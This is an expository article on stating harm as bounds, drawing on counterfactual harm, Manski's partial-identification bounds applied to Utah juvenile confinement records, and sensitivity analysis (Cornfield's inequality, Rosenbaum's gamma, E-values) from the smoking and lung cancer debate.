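# Harm guarantees stated as bounds: partial identification, sensitivity analysis and sets of causal models

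## Why a claim about harm can be a range instead of a number

Statisticians and econometricians use partial identification to study quantities that no amount of data would pin down to a single value. The analyst states the assumptions she is willing to defend, then works out every value of the quantity that agrees with both the assumptions and the data. These values often form a range. When only one value remains, the result is called point identification. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, traces the approach to Gini in 1921 and Frisch in 1934, who put bounds on the slope of a regression line when the measurements contain errors. The economist Charles Manski began developing the approach systematically in 1989.

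Someone who says that a drug, a prison sentence or a software update harmed nobody is also claiming something about what would have happened without it, and no record of that exists. The same is true of a developer who guarantees that an AI system will harm at most a certain number of its users. The developer must either assume one account of how those users would have fared without the system or calculate a bound that holds under every account consistent with the evidence.

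### Harm as a comparison with a default

The most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account: an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. In 2022 Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. It needs a measure U of how well off a person is, and a default action to compare with:

harm of action a = average of max{0, U under the default − U under a}

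Because of the maximum, some people's gains don't offset other people's losses. If only survival matters, the formula gives the share of people who die under the action but would have lived under the default. For any outcome that is either good or bad, the corresponding share is the fraction harmed.

Their example has two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The mild treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. The risky treatment cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. The mild treatment harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it. Half of the patients whom the risky treatment kills would have lived without it, so it harms 10% of all patients. Doctors prefer the mild treatment, but survival rates alone don't distinguish the two.

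Penalising bad outcomes without considering counterfactuals cannot guarantee that a system avoids needless harm. An action is needlessly harmful if an alternative was at least as good on average and did less harm. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on what the user values, for any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome, some change in the environment will make it select such an action. Retraining in the new environment does not prevent this.

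Someone has to choose the default action against which harm is measured, because data do not settle it. The appendices to *Counterfactual harm* (2022) work through the standard objections from philosophy. In one, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have enjoyed, so by a literal reading of the comparative definition she harms him. If the default is that Alice gives Bob nothing, the harm is zero. But if she is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands the clubs over, and failing to do so harms him. In another case, Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so by the literal definition Alice does not harm him. The proposed remedy is to hold Eve's behaviour fixed at what it actually was and count only the direct effect of Alice's act. These repairs work, but they require a moral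 judgement before any statistical analysis, so a guarantee of "no harm" is incomplete unless it states its baseline.

Ranking treatments by harm can also produce a cycle when outcomes have more than two levels, as *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) points out. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of patient, whose health is scored from 1 (worst) to 3 (best). Treatment A gives them 3, 1 and 2; treatment B gives them 2, 3 and 1; treatment C gives them 1, 2 and 3. Switching from A to B makes two-thirds of patients worse off, as does switching from B to C or from C back to A. This cannot happen when outcomes are simply good or bad, as they are in the example below.

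Researchers have already applied the definition to AI. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) concerns software that helps a human expert classify cases. The software does harm when the expert gets a case wrong with its help but would have got it right alone. The method searches for settings that keep the average harm below a limit the user chooses. Depending on the assumptions, observational data give an estimate of that average or only bounds on it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses an AI system's outward behaviour to derive bounds on how much harm the system itself expects its decisions to cause.

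### Why nobody sees both outcomes

A potential outcome is the outcome a person would have under a given action, whether or not anyone took that action. With two possible actions, each person has two potential outcomes, and the effect on that person is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. If a fourth grader spends the year on a new arithmetic programme, for example, nobody can observe how the same child would have done that year on the standard one. Holland argues that the problem applies even to a light switch, because someone who flicks it and sees the light come on is assuming that the light would otherwise have stayed off. She would be less sure of that assumption if the light had been flickering all evening.

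Experiments get round this problem for averages. If one randomly chosen group gets the new programme and another gets the standard programme, the difference between the group means estimates the average effect. This works because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, so we don't need to know which outcome under one programme belongs with which outcome under the other. Counting the people harmed does require matching each person's two outcomes, but an experiment gives only the share of successes under each programme.

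*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines a causal model as a set of unobserved background variables, a probability distribution over them, and equations that compute each observed variable from the background variables and other observed variables. To find out what would have happened to a person under a different action, we keep her background variables as they were, replace the equation for the action with the other action, and compute the outcome again. A complete causal model therefore gives a single number for any question about harm, but choosing the model is difficult.

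### Half succeed either way

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) starts with a kind of experiment that online companies run every day. Half of users succeed (click, buy, renew) under the old version of a product, and half succeed under the new one, so the average effect is zero. How many users would the change harm?

There are only four ways a user can respond, and the table shows two populations built from them.

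| Kind of user | Old version | New version | "No effect" population | "Full swap" population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | success | success | 50% | 0% |
| Never succeeds | failure | failure | 50% | 0% |
| Helped by the change | failure | success | 0% | 50% |
| Harmed by the change | success | failure | 0% | 50% |
| **Success rate, old version** | | | **50%** | **50%** |
| **Success rate, new version** | | | **50%** | **50%** |

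The change makes no difference to anyone in the "no effect" population, but in the "full swap" population it hurts half the users and helps the other half. The experiment would produce the same data in both populations, even with a billion users.

The fraction harmed, h, can also be any value between 0 and 0.5. Users who succeed under the old version are either harmed by the change or succeed under both versions, so the fraction who succeed under both is 0.5 − h. Users who succeed under the new version either succeed under both or are helped by the change, so the fraction helped is h. The remaining 0.5 − h never succeed. No share can be negative, so h is at most 0.5, and every value from 0 to 0.5 describes a possible population. At h = 0.25, all four kinds of user are equally common. Kallus uses this case to show that a change with zero average effect can still do harm.

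Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical version with the equations written out. In one model, a hidden coin toss decides whether a patient survives, and treatment has no effect. In the other, the coin toss decides whether the patient would survive only with treatment or only without it. Under both models, half of patients survive if treated and half survive if untreated. But if a treated patient died, the first model implies that he would certainly have died without treatment too, while the second implies that he would certainly have lived. They also prove that complete knowledge of every possible experiment leaves some counterfactual questions open for all causal models except a set that a random draw would land in with probability zero.

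### The identified set, its bounds and its width

The identified set is the set of all values of a quantity that agree with the data and the stated assumptions. In the example, the identified set for the fraction harmed is every number from 0 to 0.5. Its endpoints are the sharp bounds, the tightest that the data and assumptions allow, and its width is the upper bound minus the lower, here 0.5. Looser bounds can still be correct. Molinari calls a range an outer region if it contains the identified set plus some values that the data and assumptions rule out, and notes that outer regions are easier to compute and sometimes good enough for the decision at hand. The loosest bounds, 0 and 1, are called vacuous because they hold for any probability.

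The same reasoning works for any pair of success rates. If a share p succeeds under the old version and a share q under the new, then

max(0, p − q) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

The upper bound holds because harmed users must be among those who succeed under the old version and among those who fail under the new one. The lower bound holds because p − q equals the share of users harmed minus the share helped, so if success falls by ten percentage points, the change has harmed at least a tenth of users. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits Gadbury and colleagues with first deriving these bounds, in 2004.

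For the two treatments described earlier, 50% survive without treatment and 80% with it, so the fraction harmed lies between 0 and 0.2. The true fraction is 0 for the mild treatment and 0.1 for the risky one, but a trial of either would give the same range. The fraction would be 0.2 if everyone who died under treatment would have lived without it.

A little algebra shows that the width of the range always equals the smallest of four numbers: the success and failure rates under the old version and the success and failure rates under the new. The range is therefore widest when both versions succeed half the time. If the new version fails one user in a thousand, it has harmed at most one user in a thousand, and showing this requires no causal model. Bounds of this kind are most useful for a guarantee when failures are rare. They can also tighten when the analyst knows something about each person,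 such as age or work history.

A confidence interval measures a different kind of uncertainty, which arises because the analyst saw a sample and not the whole population. It shrinks as the sample grows. Around a success rate of 0.5, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.53 with 1,000 users in each arm, and from about 0.497 to 0.503 with 100,000. Allowing for this error, the upper bound on the fraction harmed is about 0.53 in the small experiment and about 0.503 in the large one, and recruiting more users will not bring it below 0.5. Molinari advises researchers to report an estimate of the identified set next to the confidence set, so that readers can see how much of the uncertainty more data would remove.

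Extra assumptions can remove the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the product team assumes that the new version can help users but never hurt them. The range then shrinks to the single value 0, and the team can report that the change harmed nobody, but this only repeats what they assumed. This is why Molinari describes good practice as starting from the data alone, then adding assumptions in steps and showing how each one changes the range.

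### What a checker can verify

When someone calls a bound "verified", it is worth asking what exactly they checked.

*A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) defines a bound as the smallest and largest value of a quantity across all causal models that reproduce the data and satisfy the assumptions. In the half-and-half example, a linear program finds these two values. Its unknowns are the four shares in the table, and its constraints are simple sums. Standard software can solve it, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The two populations in the table prove that the bounds are sharp, because each attains an endpoint.

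The bound also needs coverage, meaning that it holds for every model in the stated class. A causal model may have thousands of hidden variables with any distribution, but four kinds of user are enough to represent them all here. Two versions and two outcomes allow only four patterns of response, and hidden causes can only sort users into those four. Bellot relies on a general form of this result, which Zhang and colleagues proved in 2022 for variables with finitely many values. Mistakes in coverage are dangerous because the bound can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. If the "harmed" row is left out of the table, the program will correctly compute that the fraction harmed is 0. For larger problems, Bellot gives the exact conditions under which one linear program returns the sharp bounds, provided the causal diagram has at most two hidden causes in each confounded group of variables.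 Outside those conditions, the program is generally a polynomial one and often too large to solve in practice.

Arithmetic and coverage are both mathematics. A person or a proof checker can verify them without observing a single counterfactual outcome.

Whether the class contains the truth depends on whether its assumptions hold. In the half-and-half example, the class is broad and requires few assumptions. Assignment to the two versions must be random, which is true by design and which an auditor can confirm from the company's logs. Each user's outcome must also depend only on the version that user received. Kallus assumes this, but it could easily fail on a social network, where one person's experience changes what friends do. The assumption that the change never hurts anyone can be tested in only one direction. If the success rate falls, the change harmed somebody and the assumption is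 false. If the rate holds steady or rises, the assumption could still be true or false. Molinari separates refutable from non-refutable assumptions for this reason. Data can sometimes show that a class excludes the truth. But when an assumption concerns how each person's two potential outcomes are related, no data can show that the class includes the truth, because that would require observing both outcomes for the same person.

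### One model or a class of models

Someone who writes a guarantee has to decide how much to rely on this last kind of assumption. A single causal model gives definite figures that a doctor could use. Richens and colleagues fitted one to trial data on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, and found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one would cut expected harm by 90% and lose only 2% of the benefit. But the model's equation keeps each patient's random component the same at every dose, and no trial can test this, because no patient can take two different doses at the same moment. Richens and colleagues concede in the appendices that a good causal model is unlikely to be available in complex domains, and suggest using the upper bound on harm instead of the model's own figure, so that the limit on harm holds whichever compatible model is true.

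Judging each policy by its worst case over the identified set is cautious. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) notes that this is always possible but may fail to recommend anything. In the half-and-half example, a rule against changes that might harm more than a tenth of users would forbid moving to the new version, and would also forbid moving back once the new version was in place.

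Should a guarantee rely on one causal model, and fail if that model is wrong, or cover a class of models and give a range that may be too wide to act on?

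## Sentencing young offenders in Utah: bounds with no assumptions, then with some

Criminologists have long disagreed about whether confining young offenders makes them more or less likely to offend again. Some see delinquency as a symptom of an underlying problem that the state can treat in a residential facility. Others think confinement teaches a teenager to see himself as a criminal, cuts him off from ordinary life and surrounds him with other offenders. Manski and Nagin (1998), in *Bounding Disagreements About Treatment Effects*, studied this question using juvenile court records from Utah. They first calculated the range of possible effects without assuming anything about how judges choose sentences, then added assumptions to see how the range changed.

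### What the court records show

The study covers 13,197 offenders. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, describes them as males born between 1970 and 1974 who were convicted before age 16. Judges sent 11% of them to residential facilities, and 77% of this group reoffended within two years. The other 89% received sentences without confinement, and 59% of them reoffended.

The difference is 18 percentage points. If judges had sentenced at random, this would be the average effect of confinement, but they may have confined the teenagers who were most likely to reoffend anyway. *Manski Bounds* (Tabarrok 2008), lecture notes that report the study's results, also gives the difference by number of earlier referrals to the juvenile justice system. It is 9 points among offenders with none, 7 among those with one and 2 among those with two or more. Much of the 18-point gap therefore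 reflects the longer records of the confined group. Unrecorded differences between the groups could account for more of the gap, or could hide a larger effect.

### Why the range always has width 1

Suppose Utah had confined every offender. The records already contain the outcome for the 11% whom judges did confine. For the other 89% they contain nothing relevant: perhaps none of them would have reoffended after confinement, and perhaps all of them would. Manski published the resulting bounds in 1990:

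P(confined and reoffended) ≤ P(would reoffend if confined) ≤ P(confined and reoffended) + P(not confined)

In Utah the lower bound is 0.77 × 0.11, or 0.08, and adding 0.89 gives an upper bound of 0.97. The same steps give a range from 0.53 to 0.64 for a policy of confining nobody. This range is much narrower because judges already left most offenders unconfined.

The average effect of confinement is the first of these probabilities minus the second. Its upper bound takes the highest value of the first and the lowest value of the second, and its lower bound does the reverse. After some cancelling:

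upper bound = P(confined and reoffended) + P(not confined and did not reoffend)

lower bound = −[P(confined and did not reoffend) + P(not confined and reoffended)]

Every offender belongs to exactly one of the four groups in these formulas, so the four probabilities add up to 1, and the width of the range is always 1. The upper bound is a sum of probabilities and the lower bound is minus a sum of probabilities, so the range always includes zero. Before seeing any data, we would know only that the effect lies between −1 and 1. The data halve that range but can never show whether the effect is positive or negative. Manski (2013) explains in *Public Policy in an Uncertain World* that records of what people did under the sentences they received cannot refute the hypothesis that the sentence makes no difference to anyone.

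For Utah, the formulas give a range from −0.55 to 0.45. (Tabarrok reports −0.56 to 0.44; the difference is rounding.) Confinement might lower the reoffending rate by as much as 55 percentage points or raise it by as much as 45. The upper bound is also the largest possible fraction harmed, the share of offenders who would reoffend if confined but not otherwise, because anyone harmed must either have been confined and reoffended or have been unconfined and not reoffended. Unlike a randomised experiment, court records don't determine even the average effect.

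The no-assumption bounds still give legislators one useful guarantee, which doesn't depend on any theory of how judges think. Under the judges' actual sentences, 61% of offenders reoffended. If Utah stopped confining young offenders, the rate could rise to at most 63.5%, an increase of 2.5 percentage points, and it could fall by more than 8 points. Confining everyone could raise the rate by as much as 36 points or lower it by as much as 53.

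Despite their usual name, "no-assumption bounds" do need one assumption, which is that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, as in the product experiment. This would fail if the prospect of confinement deters other teenagers, because abolishing confinement would then change the behaviour of people whose own sentences stayed the same. The 2.5-point limit does not cover that effect.

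### Two accounts of how judges choose

Manski and Nagin next considered two simple theories of sentencing. In the first, which they call outcome optimisation, judges choose whichever sentence makes reoffending less likely. The offenders they left unconfined, 59% of whom reoffended, would therefore have reoffended at a rate of at least 59% if confined. The confined offenders would have reoffended at a rate of at least 77% if left unconfined. These limits narrow the range for the average effect to between −0.03 and 0.36. At best, confining everyone instead of nobody would lower the reoffending rate by 3 percentage points.

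If judges already give each offender the better sentence, neither confining every offender nor confining none can improve on their discretion. Confinement could then be bad for most offenders but right for the 11% who received it, so harm to most offenders would not be enough to show that Utah should abolish it.

The second theory is the skimming model, in which judges confine the highest-risk offenders. The confined group would have the higher reoffending rate under either sentence. If judges had confined the remaining 89%, at most 77% of them would have reoffended. If they had released the confined 11%, at least 59% of them would have reoffended. The average effect therefore lies between −0.55 and 0.18. The skimming model does not change the lower bound, but it makes the simple 18-point difference an upper bound, because under this model the comparison is biased against confinement.

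The published results divide offenders by their earlier referrals. Negative numbers mean that confinement reduces reoffending.

| Assumption | No earlier referral (7,406 offenders) | One (2,719) | Two or more (3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences as good as random | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Nothing about judges | −0.48 to 0.52 | −0.65 to 0.35 | −0.65 to 0.35 |
| Judges choose the best sentence | −0.02 to 0.50 | −0.03 to 0.26 | −0.04 to 0.13 |
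| Judges confine the riskiest | −0.48 to 0.09 | −0.65 to 0.07 | −0.65 to 0.02 |
| Best sentence, districts alike | 0.06 to 0.46 | 0.07 to 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Riskiest confined, districts alike | −0.43 to 0.03 | −0.59 to −0.08 | −0.62 to −0.11 |

Among offenders with two or more referrals, confinement could reduce reoffending by at most 4 points if judges try to prevent it, and could increase it by at most 2 points if judges lock up the worst cases. The same records will therefore lead someone who holds the first theory to lean towards the view that confinement makes things worse, and someone who holds the second to lean the other way.

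Neither theory is absurd, but outcome optimisation requires judges to predict correctly, at least on average, how offenders respond to confinement, which researchers with thousands of case files could not agree on. The skimming model requires only that judges can recognise a high-risk teenager. That seems easier, but the model could fail if judges confine some offenders because their crime was serious rather than because they are likely to reoffend.

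### Using differences between districts

The last two rows of the table add an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some recorded characteristic affects which treatment people receive but not how they respond to it. Manski and Nagin used the court district. They assumed that comparable offenders respond to each sentence in the same way wherever they live, although judges in some districts confine more of them.

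A made-up example shows why this helps. Suppose a lenient district confines 5% of offenders, and 55% of its offenders go unconfined and reoffend. The reoffending rate without confinement must then be between 0.55 and 0.60. In a stricter district, 40% are confined and 36% go unconfined and reoffend, so the range is 0.36 to 0.76. If the true rate is the same in both districts, it must lie in both ranges, and so between 0.55 and 0.60. The strict district gives the narrower range for the rate under confinement. If one district confined everybody and another nobody, comparing the two would give the average effect exactly.

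The restriction makes the results under the two theories differ more. Every interval now lies above zero if judges optimise, but two of the three lie below zero if judges skim. Tabarrok concludes that the findings follow much more from the assumptions about judges than from the data.

The positive lower bounds are suspect, though. If judges in every district choose the best sentence, the recorded reoffending rate cannot exceed either the rate from confining nobody or the rate from confining everybody. If districts are also alike, both of those rates must be at least as high as the highest rate recorded in any district. Both could equal it, which would make the average effect zero. The lower bound can be above zero only when one district's recorded rate exceeds the highest rate from confining nobody that is consistent with another district's records. No value then satisfies all the assumptions,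 so either chance has distorted the estimates or one of the assumptions is false. The assumption that districts are alike is an obvious candidate, since schools, jobs and policing differ from place to place, and the negative intervals under the skimming model depend on it too.

Random assignment of judges makes an exclusion restriction easier to defend. Aizer and Doyle (2013), in *Juvenile Incarceration, Human Capital and Future Crime*, studied more than 35,000 young offenders in a large urban county where cases were randomly assigned to judges. Some judges were much more likely than others to incarcerate. From this variation they estimated that incarceration greatly reduces high school completion and greatly increases adult incarceration. This is better evidence of harm than anything in the Utah intervals. But such estimates apply to young people whose sentence depended on which judge they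 drew, and we can learn little from them about those whom every judge would confine or every judge would release. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, objects that researchers study such groups because they can get a single number for them, even when a policy would affect everyone.

These estimates usually also assume that judges differ only in strictness, so that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would. This assumption is inconsistent with data from the prosecutors' office studied in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025), which examines proposals to make prosecutors there behave more like the most lenient tenth of their colleagues. For one proposal, showing that crime would fall requires assuming that prosecutors agree about whom to release more often than seems reasonable.

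### Assumptions about direction

An analyst who doubts that two groups are identical may still be willing to assume which one does worse. Manski and Pepper's *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* develops this kind of assumption as a weaker substitute for an exclusion restriction. For example, one could assume that offenders with longer records reoffend at least as often as those with shorter records under either sentence. A lower bound on the reoffending rate for offenders with no earlier referral would then also hold for those with one or more, and an upper bound for offenders with the longest records would also hold for everyone else.

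Another option is to assume the direction of the treatment's effect on each person, which settles the dispute by assuming the answer. The Utah range becomes −0.55 to 0 if confinement never causes anyone to reoffend, and 0 to 0.45 if it never prevents anyone from reoffending.

The same kind of assumption is more useful when people already agree on the direction of an effect and want to know its size. Manski applies it to drug doses. Trials usually compare only a few doses, but doctors often find it credible that a higher dose controls the disease at least as well and causes at least as many side effects. If 30% of patients remain ill on a low dose and 10% on a high one, then between 10% and 30% would remain ill on an untested dose between the two.

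### Confidence intervals around bounds

All these bounds are estimates, because they come from a finite number of offenders. In 2004 Imbens and Manski proposed a confidence interval for this situation. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) uses this interval, which runs from the estimated lower bound minus a multiple of its standard error to the estimated upper bound plus the same multiple of its own standard error. In large samples, a 95% interval built this way contains the true value at least 95% of the time.

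The multiple depends on the width of the range. An ordinary 95% confidence interval uses 1.96 standard errors on each side because the estimate could miss in either direction. When the range is wide, the true value can be close to only one end, so only an error at that end is likely to make the interval miss it, and 1.64 is enough. Imbens and Manski's formula raises the multiple back to 1.96 as the range shrinks towards a single point. Their interval covers the true effect with 95% probability, and an interval that covered the whole identified set with the same probability would be wider.

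In Utah, adjusting for sampling error barely changes the bounds on the average effect. Each bound has a standard error of about 0.004, so the range widens by about 0.007 at each end, from [−0.55, 0.45] to about [−0.56, 0.46]. Almost all the uncertainty comes from not observing what each offender would have done under the other sentence.

Sampling error matters more for the intervals that compare districts. These intervals use the highest of several estimated lower bounds, which tends to be too high by chance, and the lowest of several estimated upper bounds, which tends to be too low. The range is therefore too narrow on average, and the bounds can even cross. Manski and Pepper give this bias particular attention.

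### The price of a definite answer

Manski drew a general rule from studies like this one: the more an analyst assumes, the less reason others have to believe her conclusions. He called it the law of decreasing credibility. In the Utah study, nearly everyone should accept the range from −0.55 to 0.45, but narrowing it requires an assumption about judges that a reasonable person could reject.

Many researchers make the stronger claim and report one number without saying how much that number depends on the claim. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) collects examples. In March 2010 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed US laws, predicted that the health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no margin of error. For the following decade it offered only a "broad range", although the law's effects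 in the first decade were uncertain too.

When several researchers do this with different assumptions, the public gets contradictory numbers, each stated with confidence. Manski's book uses the example of the death penalty, which was suspended across the United States in 1975 and legal in 32 states by 1977. In those states the murder rate fell from 10.3 to 9.7 per 100,000 people, which suggests the penalty reduced it by 0.6. But the 1977 rate in the other states was 6.9, which suggests the penalty increased it by 2.8. Comparing the changes over time in the two groups gives an increase of 0.5. Each figure is correct under its own assumptions. In 2012 a National Research Council committee reviewed three decades of more elaborate studies and concluded that they did not show whether capital punishment raises, lowers or has no effect on the murder rate.

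When Manski first presented his bounds in public, in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." According to a story that may be apocryphal, President Lyndon Johnson dismissed an economist's forecast by saying that ranges are for cattle.

Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, answers several versions of this objection. He responds to the claim that officials cannot cope with uncertainty by arguing that people vary a great deal in how they handle it, and he adds in a 2011 paper that most survey respondents give sensible probabilities when asked. A single number makes a decision easier and can help a group coordinate, but the decision may be worse if the number is wrong. False certainty also hides the value of further research. He suggests that the Budget Office publish a low and a high estimate for each bill,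 with a central figure if Congress insists on one.

This is a better answer to the complaint that officials cannot understand ranges than to the complaint that ranges do not tell them what to do. Utah's legislators would know that 61% reoffend under the present system, and that the rate could be as high as 64% with no confinement or 97% with universal confinement. If they judged each option by its worst case, they would keep the present system whatever rates the records showed, because the present rate always falls inside both ranges. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems* (2023) proves more generally that, under partial identification, worst-case rules preserve the status quo regardless of the data. Manski prefers to choose the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best available one, a rule that gives the present system no special protection.

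## Smoking and lung cancer: how strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Settling the dispute about confinement from the Utah records required an assumption about judges, and the answer depended on which assumption was chosen. Sensitivity analysis is a compromise in which the analyst accepts that there may be unobserved confounding, meaning an unrecorded factor that influences both who receives a treatment and how they fare. She then chooses a number, called the sensitivity parameter, that limits how strong the confounding can be. Raising it widens the range of possible effects, so she can find how much confounding would overturn her conclusion. The method began with an argument about smoking and lung cancer.

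### Fisher's gene

In 1950 the British epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported a strong association between smoking and lung cancer. Studies that followed smokers and nonsmokers over time found the same association, and in 1957 the UK's Medical Research Council concluded that smoking was the main cause of the disease. Several statisticians objected (Ye and Zhao, 2023, *Lecture 3*).

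The most eminent sceptic was Ronald Fisher, a smoker who had done more than anyone to establish the randomised experiment. In a 1957 letter to the *British Medical Journal*, he gave two other explanations for the association. The early stages of cancer might lead people to smoke, or a common cause, such as genes, might influence both smoking and cancer.

He then looked for evidence that genes affect smoking. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), he reported that 51% of fraternal pairs of German twins had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with only 24% of identical pairs. Critics replied that identical twins might copy each other more. In *Cancer and Smoking* (1958), Fisher answered with data on female twins. Smoking habits were alike in 23 of 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth, and in 21 of 26 pairs raised together. He also pointed out that lung cancer patients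 were less likely to inhale than other patients, which would mean that inhaling protects people if an association were enough to show cause.

The twin data are good evidence that genes influence whether people smoke. They do not show that the same genes cause lung cancer, or how strong either influence would have to be to explain the association between smoking and lung cancer.

### Nine times as common

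Fisher's objection applies to any study without random assignment. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues replied by calculating what properties his gene would need in order to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (Schield, 1999) reprints their proof.

Suppose smoking has no effect on lung cancer and a gene accounts for the whole association. Let r₁ be the cancer rate among people with the gene and r₂ the lower rate among people without it. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have the gene and p₂ the share of nonsmokers who have it. Then

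rate among smokers = p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₂

rate among nonsmokers = p₂r₁ + (1 − p₂)r₂

If only people with the gene get lung cancer, r₂ is zero, and the first rate divided by the second is p₁/p₂. The gene must then be nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers for smokers to have nine times the risk. If people without the gene sometimes get lung cancer, their cases bring the ratio of the two rates closer to 1, so the gene must be more than nine times as common among smokers.

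This condition, Cornfield's inequality, is hard to satisfy. At most a ninth of nonsmokers could carry the gene, because otherwise more than 100% of smokers would have to carry it. The gene would also have to be very dangerous. Even if it multiplied the risk of cancer by ten and 1% of nonsmokers carried it, 98% of smokers would have to carry it.

Cornfield and colleagues wrote that nobody had found or suggested such a factor, and that the evidence was sufficient for public health measures. According to Schield, Fisher never replied. Schield contrasts the ninefold requirement with the roughly twofold difference in the twin data, but those data measure how often twins differ in their habits, not how common any gene is among smokers. The ninefold requirement concerns the gene's prevalence, which Fisher had not estimated.

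The argument depends on measuring risk as a ratio, which the statistician Joseph Berkson had criticised in 1958. In figures he took from Doll and Hill, heavy smokers died of lung cancer at a rate of 1.66 per 1,000 men and nonsmokers at a rate of 0.07. The ratio is about 24, but the difference is only 1.59 per 1,000, which is smaller than the difference of 1.77 for coronary thrombosis. Cornfield and colleagues preferred ratios for judging whether an effect is real, but agreed that differences matter for public health once that is known. A gene that always caused lung cancer would have to be only 0.16 percentage points more common among heavy smokers than among nonsmokers to produce the difference of 1.59. If it were the only cause, it would also have to be about 24 times as common.

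*Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) found that two considerations carried the most weight in the US reports of 1964 and 1982: the strength of the association and its coherence, which included whether heavier smokers had a higher risk. Some researchers later inverted Cornfield's argument to dismiss any risk ratio below 3. In a 2009 commentary that Schield quotes, Jan Vandenbroucke objects that the original paper supports no such rule. More hidden factors could explain a small ratio than a large one, but this does not mean that one of them does.

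### Matched pairs and biased coins

Cornfield's inequality does not account for the possibility that chance partly explains a study's results. In 1987 the statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a method that handles both confounding and chance. Researchers first match each smoker with a nonsmoker who has the same recorded characteristics, such as age and occupation. If nothing unrecorded affects who smokes, each member of a pair was equally likely to be the smoker.

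Rosenbaum's parameter Γ (gamma) limits how unfair the coin can be. It is the largest factor by which the odds of smoking can differ between two people with the same recorded characteristics. The odds are the probability of smoking divided by the probability of not smoking. If exactly one member of such a pair smokes, each member's probability of being the smoker lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ). The coin is fair if Γ is 1, and can land on one side up to 83% of the time if Γ is 5.

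A standard example uses 36,975 pairs of one smoker and one nonsmoker. In 122 pairs exactly one person developed lung cancer, and in 110 of those it was the smoker. If smoking had no effect and each person in a pair was equally likely to be the smoker, we would expect about 61, and chance would almost never produce 110. Suppose instead that a hidden factor made the person with cancer Γ times as likely as the other to be the smoker, which is the largest bias Γ allows. With Γ = 5 we would expect about 102, and 110 or more would occur 2.3% of the time. With Γ = 6, 110 or more would occur 9.7% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer holds until Γ reaches about 5.5.

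Ye and Zhao compare this threshold to a p-value. It is used to judge whether bias could explain a result, as a p-value is used to judge whether chance could. Neither proves that smoking causes cancer. Someone still has to argue that a hidden factor that strong is unlikely, for example because a gene with such a large effect on lung cancer would not fit what we know about how genes affect other common diseases.

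Rosenbaum's worst case is severe because it allows the hidden factor to predict cancer almost perfectly. A less perfect predictor would need a stronger link with smoking to produce the same bias. For example, a factor that multiplied the odds of smoking and the odds of cancer by 9.9 each would be equivalent to a Γ of 5.

### The E-value

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, limit both links. Let a be how many times more common a hidden trait is among smokers than among nonsmokers, and let b be how many times it multiplies the risk of cancer. Cornfield's two equations show how large a risk ratio such a trait could create if smoking did nothing. The worst case is that every smoker has the trait and one in a nonsmokers has it. Smokers then have b times the basic risk, nonsmokers have 1 + (b − 1)/a times the basic risk, and dividing the first by the second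 gives

bounding factor = ab / (a + b − 1)

Ding and VanderWeele prove that the same formula covers hidden factors with many levels, and any combination of hidden factors, if a and b are the largest ratios between levels. The true risk ratio is at least the observed ratio divided by the bounding factor.

Their example is a study by Hammond and Horn, in which smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers (95% confidence interval 8.02 to 14.36). If a and b are both 5, the bounding factor is 2.78, so the true ratio is at least 3.86. If both are 10, it is at least 2.04. Cornfield's inequality is the special case in which b has no limit. Under it, a hidden trait must be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers to explain the whole association. If b is also limited to 10.73, a trait exactly that much more common among smokers is not enough, because the true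 ratio is still at least 1.91.

The E-value is how large a and b must both be to explain the whole association. Replacing both by E and setting the bounding factor equal to the observed risk ratio RR gives E² = RR(2E − 1). The relevant solution of this quadratic equation is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For smoking, the E-value is 10.73 + √(10.73 × 9.73) = 20.95. The same formula gives 15.52 for the lower end of the confidence interval. If one of the two links were weaker than the E-value, the other would have to be stronger. For example, a trait 15 times as common among smokers would have to multiply the risk of cancer by about 35.

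A much weaker hidden cause could explain the Utah figures. Confined offenders reoffended at 1.31 times the rate of the others (77% against 59%), so the E-value is only 1.9.

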